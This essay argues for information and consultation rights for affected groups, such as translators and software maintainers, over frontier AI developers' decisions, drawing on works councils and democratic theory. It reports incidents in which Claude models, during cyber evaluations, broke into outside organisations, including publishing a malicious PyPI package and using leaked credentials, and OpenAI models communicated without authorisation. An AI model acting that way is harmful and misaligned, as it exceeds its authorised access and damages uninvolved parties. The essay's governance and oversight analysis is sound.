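# Information and Consultation Rights for Affected Groups in Frontier AI Development

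## Information and consultation rights, and who has them at AI companies now

An information right entitles people to learn certain facts about an organisation's plans by a set time. A consultation right entitles them to give an opinion before the organisation decides, and to get a reasoned reply. Employees in much of Europe hold both rights against their employers. The proposal for AI would extend such rights to people outside the company, on the grounds that a few frontier developers make decisions whose effects fall largely on others. Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. An affected group is a set of people whose important interests a developer's decision can seriously help or harm, whether or not they use its products. Translators are a plausible example, as are the volunteers who maintain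 the public code libraries that most software depends on.

For now, outsiders who want to know what a frontier developer is doing mostly have to ask. An exchange between members of Congress and Anthropic in August and September 2026 gives some idea of how much they can learn by asking.

### The Casar letters

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the three cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement of a similar failure on July 21 prompted it to look. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test environment. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most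 Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

Eleven days after the disclosure, 22 members of Congress wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking the company to release the logs to the public and answer 17 questions by August 24 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Some of the questions were about chronology. Others were about the company's practices, including whether it had verified the integrity of its evaluation partner's environment, how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container (the sealed-off space where it is supposed to work), and how many of those events the company had reported to anyone.

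Anthropic replied on August 24. According to Casar (2026), the Texas Democrat who led the signatories, the company conceded that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, and that it began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic also assured the members that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. But it did not release the logs, and Casar judged that it had not fully answered most of the questions, including the one about models leaving their containers. In a follow-up letter of September 2, he called the response "insufficient", set a new deadline of September 15, and pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could test the assurance about safeguards while the company withheld the logs. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*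 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) reports a similar rebuke to OpenAI, which had received a similar request from 29 members.

Anthropic published more in September, in an assessment that reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic said it had notified all the affected parties, released the Mythos 5 transcript, and signed an agreement giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. It also took back part of its July account, in which it had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude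 said.

Question 16 in the August letter had raised that point. Anthropic was already running follow-up experiments when it replied, so it would be too much to credit the letter with the change of mind. But the question was a good one, and the people who asked it had no access to the evidence.

The members could not compel an answer with a letter, because subpoenas come from committees, which the majority party controls. They also wanted hearings, but for that they needed to persuade the Speaker of the House, and The Next Web saw no sign that he had acted. All of their questions were about things that had already happened.

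### From information to co-decision

How much a right would have changed their position depends on its strength. An information right gives its holder specified facts by a specified time but leaves the decision to the company. A consultation right also requires the company to wait for the holder's opinion and answer it with reasons, though the company may then proceed as planned. Under a co-decision right, or consent right, the company cannot act until the holder agrees. Works councils, the bodies that employees elect in many European companies, hold all three kinds of right on different subjects.

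Any of these can be a standing right, meaning that it applies to every decision of a given kind without a new invitation from the company. A representative body would normally exercise the right, because the members of a large group, such as a few million translators, cannot all read a confidential briefing. Such a body acts for one or more affected groups and fills its seats by a stated rule.

Suppose a developer faces the kind of decision that led to the Anthropic incidents. It wants to test a new model's hacking ability, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, in an environment that another firm runs. Suppose also that a representative body acts for the maintainers of public software repositories such as PyPI.

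With no right, the maintainers hear about the test only if something goes wrong and somebody notices. With an information right, they learn two weeks ahead that the test is coming, who is hosting it and whom to call. They can watch new uploads more closely that week, but they cannot change the test. With a consultation right, the developer has to ask them first, and someone on the body would probably ask whether anyone had checked that the network was disconnected. Members of Congress asked Anthropic nearly the same question in August, seven months after the first incident. Under a consultation right, the question would come before the test, and the developer would have to give a reasoned answer. With a co-decision right, the test does not start until the body is satisfied, perhaps because an independent engineer has confirmed the isolation. This is the strongest protection, but it also has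 the largest drawback, because the test is meant to find out how dangerous the model is, and a body that is slow to decide delays that finding.

In this example, most of the benefit arguably comes from adding consultation to information. The open connection was an oversight, and Anthropic had no interest in leaving it open, but it lacked someone to ask. Consultation may produce only a polite letter of refusal when the company and the group want opposite things, as when a developer plans to release a product that will take over much of the group's paid work.

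### What a frontier developer decides

The rights also need something to attach to. A developer's main decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Data and labour sourcing. The company picks the text, images and code that a model will learn from, and hires the people who write and grade examples for it.
2. The start of training. Managers commit computing power to a new training run, and with it to a more capable model.
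3. The model constitution. The company writes down how its model should behave and uses the document in training.
4. Risk thresholds. The company names the levels of dangerous ability at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back.
5. Internal use. Staff put the model to work inside the company, sometimes well before anyone outside can use it.
6. Release. The company settles who gets the model and with which safeguards.
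7. Incident response. When something goes wrong, the company chooses whom to tell, how soon, and whether to suspend anything in the meantime.
8. Withdrawal. The company retires a model or pulls it back, and everyone who relied on it has to move.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations that it runs before release, so a right that began at release, the stage that gets most of the public attention, would have come too late for the owners of the systems that Claude entered. Companies also set their own risk thresholds, which go a long way towards determining what they will release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on how they evaluate and mitigate severe risks, and that four more joined later. Publishing a policy lets outsiders see the thresholds but gives them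 no part in setting them.

### Who sees what beforehand

Managers and technical staff have the most access to information. Anthropic has said that a person with an employee's access can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions that govern how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to the people responsible. This access does not ensure that the right people learn of a problem in time. Casar's September letter cites an admission by OpenAI that one of its internal teams had noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, nearly two months before the company disclosed the resulting break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody escalated what the team had noticed. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, points out that OpenAI employees made the safety decisions at every stage of that episode, including how quickly to resume training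 and testing the same models after a partial fix.

It is less clear what information directors and investors receive. Company law generally lets directors ask management for the information they need and gives investors much less access, but this general rule doesn't show what a director of Anthropic or OpenAI actually reads before a training run begins.

Governments get some access to AI models before release, mostly by agreement. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models early (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that the company had made "many changes" during talks with US officials (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*,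 2026). The public cannot easily tell what standard the officials were applying, because the government has kept its rules for frontier models private. Nolan found that this decision was unpopular with smaller developers (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

Access by agreement also lasts only as long as the agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 and reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to "a top British AI safety institute", presumably the same one, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Whatever its reasons, Anthropic could not have declined if the institute had a standing right of access.

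The public sees only what the companies publish: safety policies, system cards that describe how a model behaved in tests, and redacted risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish more because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its approach is to show this material to outside evaluators instead and have them report their conclusions.

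### The pledges to evaluators

External evaluators, the outside technical organisations that test a developer's models or practices, are the outsiders whose position changed most in 2026. OpenAI had earlier given such groups early versions of GPT-5 to test, which is useful but shows little of how a company works. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026, with Audrey Tang). Both companies also agreed to outside evaluation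 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, redact evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on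 it.

Even so, access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report let METR's evaluators raise a disagreement that no ordinary reader could have raised. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) they found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

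OpenAI's version came on November 16 and is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

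*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). On the published terms, they seem to be right. A six-week review of one set of evaluations is useful, but employees' access is not normally limited to a single topic. OpenAI presents the pilot as a first phase, so later phases may meet the pledge.

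Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is working to an outside standard here, because none exists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that the question of how to fund them is also unsettled. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own principles for assessors in September, including that the company should have time to fix problems before findings are released.

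### Whether any affected group has a standing right

None of these arrangements gives an affected group a right to information or consultation. The US agency that gets early access is part of the government. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. The embedded teams come closer to having a standing role, at least at Anthropic, where they are promised ongoing access. But the companies select them for technical skill and independence, and their job is to judge whether models and practices are safe. Nobody elected them to represent translators or software maintainers, and they have no duty to consult those groups. Landemore and Tang also doubt that evaluators engaged by the labs, using thresholds the labs define, will reassure a rival company or government. Affected groups have at least as much reason to doubt these evaluators.

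Amodei wrote in the September essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". The essay's three-step plan relies on evaluators, coordination among companies and democratic governments, and coordination between those governments and authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Neither the three steps nor the five principles include one for affected groups.

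A private arrangement, say between a developer and a trade union or a patients' association, is harder to rule out. If one exists, it is not part of the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, and groups outside it could hardly rely on it. Anthropic did notify the organisations whose systems Claude entered, after the fact.

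## Deciding whether affected groups should have these rights

No affected group can now insist that a frontier developer tell it anything in advance. The main argument for changing that runs in five steps:

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that seriously affect their important interests.
2. Some decisions by frontier developers affect people in that way.
3. Elections, regulators, courts and markets do not give those people a say in time.
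4. A say is worth little to people who don't know what the company is planning.
5. So these people should have standing rights to information and consultation.

No step in the argument is obviously false. The step about elections and regulators is probably the hardest to defend, and the step about who deserves a say needs to be narrowed somewhat before it is usable.

### Whether being affected earns a say

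The opening premise is a cautious version of what political theorists call the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Justinian's law code, which required everyone's approval for whatever touched everyone alike. The principle is appealing because, as *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) points out, people without a say in the decisions that shape their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

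The problem with the principle is that it would include nearly everyone. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the outcome depends partly on who takes part. Applying the principle consistently therefore means including everyone whom any of the options might affect. Robert Goodin, a political theorist who defended the principle in an influential 2007 article, accepted that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Robert Dahl, whose 1970 formulation is the usual modern starting point, thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He then repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that the friend's people should vote in US elections.

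Goodin's version would give some eight billion people a vote on Anthropic's next training run. That amounts to a proposal for a world parliament, which no AI company could set up. The premise above is more modest, because it covers only serious effects on important interests and offers a say, which need not be a vote. Fung and Gray count speaking before a council as influence, and even a requirement that the decision-maker review the effects on other people. A company can also consult translators without first deciding whether some people's votes should count for more than others'. Dahl wondered whether people who pay more tax should have more voice, and Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare rules for giving more voting weight to people with more at stake.

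Even the modest version has counterexamples. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but none has a right to take part in it. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, agrees, though he adds that law and custom had already narrowed the woman's options. Business decisions can be similar. A new café may ruin the old one across the street, but hardly anyone thinks the new owner should have consulted the old one. Translators who lose work to a better model are in an uncomfortably similar position to the old café's owner.

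Some affected groups may have another argument, based on what they contributed. Laura Valentini, a political philosopher who lived in Britain without citizenship during the Brexit referendum, concluded that she had deserved some influence over it. Fung and Gray report that she based this on her contribution to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, and did not think being affected was enough. Translators whose published work went into a model's training data could make a similar argument, as could the maintainers of public code libraries, but the café owner could not.

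The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a power, as citizens are subject to laws. A frontier developer does not give orders to translators, so on this view it owes them no say, though it might owe one to its users. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. The designers may be coercing the user through the assistant, but only if the user has no easy alternative. A user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to a butcher is no more coerced than someone shopping at a supermarket that doesn't sell meat.

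If the all-subjected principle is right, then, competition between models weakens the case for a say, and people who never use a model have almost no case. The second result is hard to accept, because the organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests had not agreed to anything and could not have switched to a competitor. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties of its own, and that it may be best to treat it as one part of the all-affected principle.

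So affected groups have a claim to these rights, but its strength depends on how a company affects them. The claim is strong when the company exposes them to a danger they never accepted. It is weaker, though still real, when the company builds on their work or leaves them dependent on its product. It is very weak when the company only competes with them.

### Which decisions reach people directly

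Developers can object that most harms arise after they release a general-purpose model, when thousands of other organisations choose what to do with it. A publisher may decide to stop paying translators. A hospital may decide to let the model sort its patients, and the developer may not know that the hospital exists. The publisher and the hospital know the work concerned and can change their plans, so they seem to be the right organisations to consult the people affected.

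This is correct for many harms. One way to find the exceptions is to ask whether a careful customer could have prevented the harm. No customer was in a position to stop the models in Anthropic's security tests from breaking into companies. When a developer retires a model, the organisations that built on it can prepare, but they can't keep it running. When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, everyone who builds on that model starts from the same refusals.

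Release is a mixed case. A single translation agency can refuse to use a new model, but if its competitors adopt it and halve their prices, the refusal won't protect its translators for long. Once the model is widely available, agencies have much less choice than they seem to. The developer's decision about when to release the model, and at what price, may be the last point at which consultation could change much. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) observes that a small number of companies, and an even smaller number of people inside them, control the deployment of frontier systems.

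The argument for giving these rights to particular groups is strongest where the effects are concentrated. Such rights make little sense for the decision to start a large training run if the worry is that a much more capable model could cause a catastrophe. Everyone bears that risk, and translators have no more at stake than dentists. A government is better placed to represent everyone, or perhaps a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to hear evidence and make recommendations.

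### Whether elected governments already do the job

Elected governments exist partly to protect people from what companies do, so why should translators get a second channel? Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI decisions, partly because it would duplicate existing governance and partly because it takes a lot of resources. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers some support for this view, since it recommends making the rules for AI in venues that a political community already recognises as authoritative. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but they allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

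A standing right could also treat groups unfairly by tilting decisions towards whoever is best organised. Suppose a new model will cost translators half their income and will let patients in small clinics talk to a doctor in their own language. A legislature answers to both groups, but a translators' body answers only to translators and has no reason to bring up the patients. The patients could have a body too, but people who each gain a little seldom organise as well as people who stand to lose their living.

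However, governments can err in the other direction, by overlooking harm to a few communities. Elected politicians oversaw the trade liberalisation of the 1990s, which IHRB compares with AI because gains spread thinly across whole countries obscured heavy losses in particular towns.

Existing checks on AI developers also tend to come too late. Even the members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic were asking about events that were already over. The US agency that gets early access to models follows rules that are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone raised their concerns. Courts mostly act after the damage is done. They can sometimes stop a company beforehand, but only if somebody knows what it is about to do. Markets respond to customers, but the people who maintain PyPI had not bought the security test that affected them.

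Some affected people live outside the country where the AI is developed. A translator in Lima, for example, has no vote in the United States. Her own government can regulate what companies sell in Peru, but it has little control over what they train in California. She is actually in the situation that Dahl's friend described half in jest.

An essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin (2026) goes further. It argues against leaving AI to elected officials, partly because of what its author expects from nationalisation under the current US administration, and proposes starting with who is affected and how deeply. But even if affected groups distrust one administration, they still need a government to pass the law that gives them a right against a company, and a court to enforce it.

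That is also the best reply to the objection. If a legislature creates the right, elected representatives have decided that this is how companies should hear the people they affect. Legislatures created works councils in the same way. The objection still applies to a voluntary scheme that a company offers as a substitute for regulation, and to a veto that would let one group block what parliament allows. The main remaining objection to a statutory right to be heard is Himmelreich's complaint about the resources it would take.

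The case for these rights would be weaker still if a regulator saw the company's plans in advance and had to hear affected groups itself, because a separate right against the company might then add little. But even a detailed law doesn't guarantee such a regulator. The EU's AI Act, for example, relies heavily on technical standards and voluntary codes, and *From technology to democracy* questions whether these expert-driven mechanisms leave room for participation.

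### The price of telling people

Being consulted is of little use to people who live near a planned data centre if they don't have the facts about it. According to IHRB, technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep affected communities, researchers and journalists from seeing how much energy and water individual data centres use. A resident at a public meeting can say she is worried about the river, but not whether the data centre will take a hundredth of its water or a third.

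Few people would deny that affected groups need information to have a say, but they disagree about the drawbacks of providing it. Notice periods cause delays, which can do harm when a company needs to fix a security flaw or test for dangerous abilities. Competitors would like to know what a company will release and when, and each additional person who hears a secret may pass it on.

The risk of leaks grows quickly with the size of the body. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking any given briefing. With 20 members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for a single briefing and about 87% over ten. With five members, the chance falls to about 5% for a single briefing and 40% over ten, which is still high, and a body of five represents fewer kinds of people.

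The usual answer is that affected groups need to know how a decision will affect them, but seldom how the model works. Advance notice of a hacking test would give the maintainers of a code repository most of the information they need. The notice would not help a competitor build a better model, though an attacker might want to know the date. Translators are a harder case because they would want to know how well the next model translates and when it will come out, and competitors and investors want the same information.

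METR's redacted reports on Anthropic suggest that partial disclosure can work, though it has drawbacks. A representative body with less technical skill would probably see less than METR's evaluators did, and understand less of it. Deadlines and confidentiality rules can reduce the drawbacks of disclosure but won't remove them. The depth of disclosure therefore has to vary with the decision, but the remaining drawbacks don't justify disclosing nothing.

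### From a claim to a standing right

A standing right to consultation has an advantage over letting companies consult when they think it sensible, because the right applies even when nobody suspects a problem. A company left to decide for itself will be tempted to skip the decisions on which it expects a fight, and it will certainly skip those where it sees no problem. Anthropic, for example, saw no problem with its test environment.

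A more awkward objection is that giving affected groups a say may be the wrong remedy. Carens separates the question of who should decide from the question of which options are acceptable at all. A decision can include everyone and still be unjust, and desperate people will agree to almost anything. The companies that Claude broke into needed the break-ins prevented, rather than a vote on whether they should happen. Anna Stilz, another political theorist whom Fung and Gray discuss, similarly doubts that inclusion protects people's most important interests, because a minority can have its say and still lose.

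This seems right, and it means that safety rules and liability should come before consultation. But rules work best against harms that somebody foresaw. The law already prohibited breaking into other people's computers, but that did not help with an open connection that nobody had noticed. Consultation can prompt a company to look for such mistakes, but the company should not be able to use it to buy permission for something otherwise wrong.

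The five steps do not explain why translators should have a right to be consulted but not a veto. The reason is that the opening premise also applies to other people with important interests in the decision, including the patients in the clinics. A veto for translators would override the patients' equal claim to be heard. A group that bears almost all of the danger from a decision would have a better case for a veto, but such decisions are probably rare.

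### What affected people know

A separate argument has nothing to do with what anyone is owed. Affected people may simply know things that the company does not.

Fung and Gray give an example from a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich. The Gates Foundation put some $100 million into AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked. Some critics blame the programme, which paid far more than the going rate and may have drawn doctors and other health workers away from primary care. The people who suffered the consequences had little chance to influence the foundation's decisions. If the critics are right, a midwife would presumably have noticed her colleagues leaving, but nobody can know whether the foundation would have listened to her.

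AI developers can have similar blind spots. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that benchmarks average over users, so a model can consistently fail a minority and still score high. They gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information. By their criteria, only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. The study was a pilot with synthetic prompts. It also shows that researchers can find some of these failures with a better test, without consulting anyone.

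Steingrüber and Baum are wary of the broader claim that people know best what is good for them. Its defenders have to explain why voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests, and show that participation avoids the biases they attribute to experts. The argument for consultation rests on a much weaker claim, that the group knows something relevant that the developer doesn't and says it while the developer can still act. This is very likely for people who run a software repository and less likely for a random sample of the public.

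### Whether a fair procedure wins acceptance

People are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) draws on research going back to the 1970s. This research has repeatedly found that people want an opportunity to be heard and want to see that whoever decides is willing to consider their needs.

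In a 2019 experiment, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to divide goods among group members. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after they could discuss the result, try alternatives and change it, even though 80% of the groups kept the original allocation.

This suggests that, for frontier AI, information alone will not win much acceptance, which favours adding consultation. But the participants could change the outcome, and a consultation right does not give anyone that power. The closest it comes is the reasoned reply, which at least lets people see whether the company took them seriously. Wielinga and Buijsman also acknowledge that participants may have accepted the result because they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already done well. If so, a company with a bad plan should expect consultation to make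 the plan less popular.

IHRB reports that communities near data centres often say companies consult them but don't listen to them. It says the companies collect information without sharing power. People consulted this way may well trust the company less afterwards.

### The "right to AI" and the charge of cover

Some scholars think information and consultation are far too little. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that every affected person and community should have a right to help govern AI systems, including their objectives, data practices and risk thresholds. They call this a "power right" and contrast it with narrower rights to information or redress. They model it on Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape a city together instead of leaving it to planners and markets. They give four grounds: democratic legitimacy,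 justice for minorities who are poorly represented in the data, people's ability to form their own views, and society's role in producing the data.

Their scale has four levels. At the first, people are merely consumers. At the second, companies take some feedback. At the third, governments set the rules, and at the fourth, citizens control the systems, perhaps through assemblies or cooperatives that own the training data. They adapted the scale from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. Arnstein classed both informing and consultation as tokenism, so the rights in the five-step argument would not reach the upper rungs of her ladder. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a related complaint about the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Publishing these documents makes them transparent, but no democratic body has authorised their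 contents.

Most of the examples behind the right to AI are small or local. In one of the nine that Mushkani and colleagues review, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. On historical data, it sent more to poorer communities than human staff had, and participants said they trusted it more. But they were already partners in a shared project, which is hardly true of translators and OpenAI. A later version of the argument, *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), is a doctoral thesis about public space in cities. It lists disclosure and notice among people's minimum entitlements, along with participation "as power" and a right to contest decisions. A city can write such terms into its contracts when it buys an AI system, but most affected groups buy nothing from a frontier developer that would give them similar leverage.

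Mushkani and colleagues accept that citizens would need experts in fields such as medicine and aviation. Communities would set the aims, and specialists would work out the technical details. For frontier models, aims and technical details are hard to separate. A risk threshold is a judgement about how much danger to accept, but nobody can set one sensibly without understanding what the tests measure. The right to AI is a good reminder that consultation is a weak form of participation, but it is much less clear how anyone would build stronger forms inside a company like Anthropic.

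Other critics doubt that companies should run participation at all, because it may serve mainly to make their decisions look legitimate. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue that technology companies use the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a blog post about a paper written with the political scientist Hahrie Han, criticizes proposals that use democratic tools to give AI legitimacy without real accountability, and cites a call for applications from OpenAI. Mushkani and colleagues share this worry, and use "participation-washing" to mean inviting people to participate without giving them power over the result.

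A standing right partly answers the objection that companies can consult people for show. When consultation is voluntary, the company chooses whom to consult, on what and when, and it can stop when the answers become inconvenient. Under a right, it controls none of these and must give reasons when it rejects a request. But however the right is worded, the company could still hold many consultations, reply politely each time, change nothing, and then tell legislators that regulation is unnecessary because it already listens to everyone.

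### Objections that only evidence can settle

No amount of data would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether being affected is enough to entitle a group to a say, or whether it is unfair for translators to have both a vote and a hearing.

Whether consultation merely gives companies cover depends on what happens in practice. If companies that must consult hardly ever change a plan as a result, the critics are right, whatever the theoretical merits of consultation. A fair test would count changes to decisions rather than meetings held or satisfaction scores. It would also have to allow for companies that drop their worst plans before anyone sees them because they know they would have to explain them.

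Researchers can also count leaks and delays. The 1% in the example above was invented, but works councils have handled confidential business plans for decades, and their record should give some idea of the real figure. To test the claim that affected people spot what developers miss, researchers need to compare what those people found with what good external evaluators would have found. For the claim about public acceptance, the useful cases are those where people were heard but the decision went against them.

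Whether consultation delays or replaces regulation is the hardest of these to test, because it requires guessing what legislators would otherwise have done. It also matters a great deal, since a modest right would leave the groups that hold it worse off if it made a strong regulator less likely.

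## Deciding who counts as affected and who may speak for them

A legislature that grants these rights has to say who holds them. "Everyone affected" is too vague, because a company could read it as nobody in particular and a court as the whole world.

Existing law offers limited help in deciding who counts as affected. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveys American and European laws, drafts and guidance that give affected groups some part in governing data and AI. Some of these texts mention civil society organisations, some mention "impacted groups", and some single out marginalised communities, but few define their terms. Colorado's law on government use of facial recognition does. It borrows a definition from environmental law, under which a neighbourhood qualifies if, for example, more than 40% of its households have low incomes.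 That definition may work for street cameras, but it doesn't suit a group such as translators, who live in many different places.

Nearly all the provisions are also voluntary, with phrases such as "where appropriate", and none requires a company to adopt a group's recommendations. Almost none explain what it means to represent a group. Colorado's task force on facial recognition must include one member who represents disproportionately impacted communities, which is hard for one person to do.

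Kaminski and Malgieri want legislators to require consultation, or at least to require companies to record the objections they override. They also propose a group right to contest an AI system, under which enough objections would trigger a new risk assessment or even a recall. They are more tentative about who should qualify, saying that the answers are still developing and don't all come from law.

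### A test in five questions

Human rights practice supplies most of a usable test. Under the United Nations' *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for assessing AI systems, adds probability. It also asks assessors to consider the views of people who have little ability to influence how a system is designed and used. Put together, these give five questions to ask about a planned decision:

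1. How bad would the harm be for a person it reached?
2. How likely is it?
3. Could anyone undo it?
4. How many people would it reach?
5. Do those people have another way to be heard before the decision?

If the first four were scored and multiplied together, the number of people would outweigh everything else. A slightly more annoying chatbot for a billion users would then rank above ten thousand translators losing their livelihoods. The Council of Europe guidance leaves room for both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many.

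A better rule is that a group counts as affected when the harm would be serious for its members, has a realistic chance of happening, and would come before anyone had to listen to them. If the harm would be irreversible, a smaller chance should be enough. The size of the group then matters mainly for designing the body that represents it.

This test will miss some people who ought to be heard for other reasons. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) examines a school of software design that counts someone as a stakeholder only if the system affects them. Software that predicts reoffending is unlikely to affect a legislator, so designers who follow this definition have no reason to consult one, even though the software bears on public policy. But legislators and regulators have powers of their own, so there is no need to broaden the test to cover them.

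### Data workers and people who live near data centres

Data workers write, label and grade the material that models learn from. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 of them in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so the respondents may be unhappier than average. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training, which ought to interest developers as much as unions.

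Data workers have a strong case on the five questions. Many of them are already being seriously harmed. Better pay would repair some of the harm, though not the effects of watching violent videos all day. They also have few ways to be heard, because they work for contractors rather than the developer and their contracts often forbid them to talk about the work, as Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. They should qualify at least for decisions about data and labour sourcing.

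Elected local councils, which seem to give residents near a planned data centre a channel already, have often promised to keep quiet. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a nondisclosure agreement. WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals* describes similar agreements behind four of Wisconsin's seven major pending projects. A resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, complained that people there had four months between learning of a data centre and the city's approval of it, while the city and the developer had more than two years (Minnesota House of Representatives).

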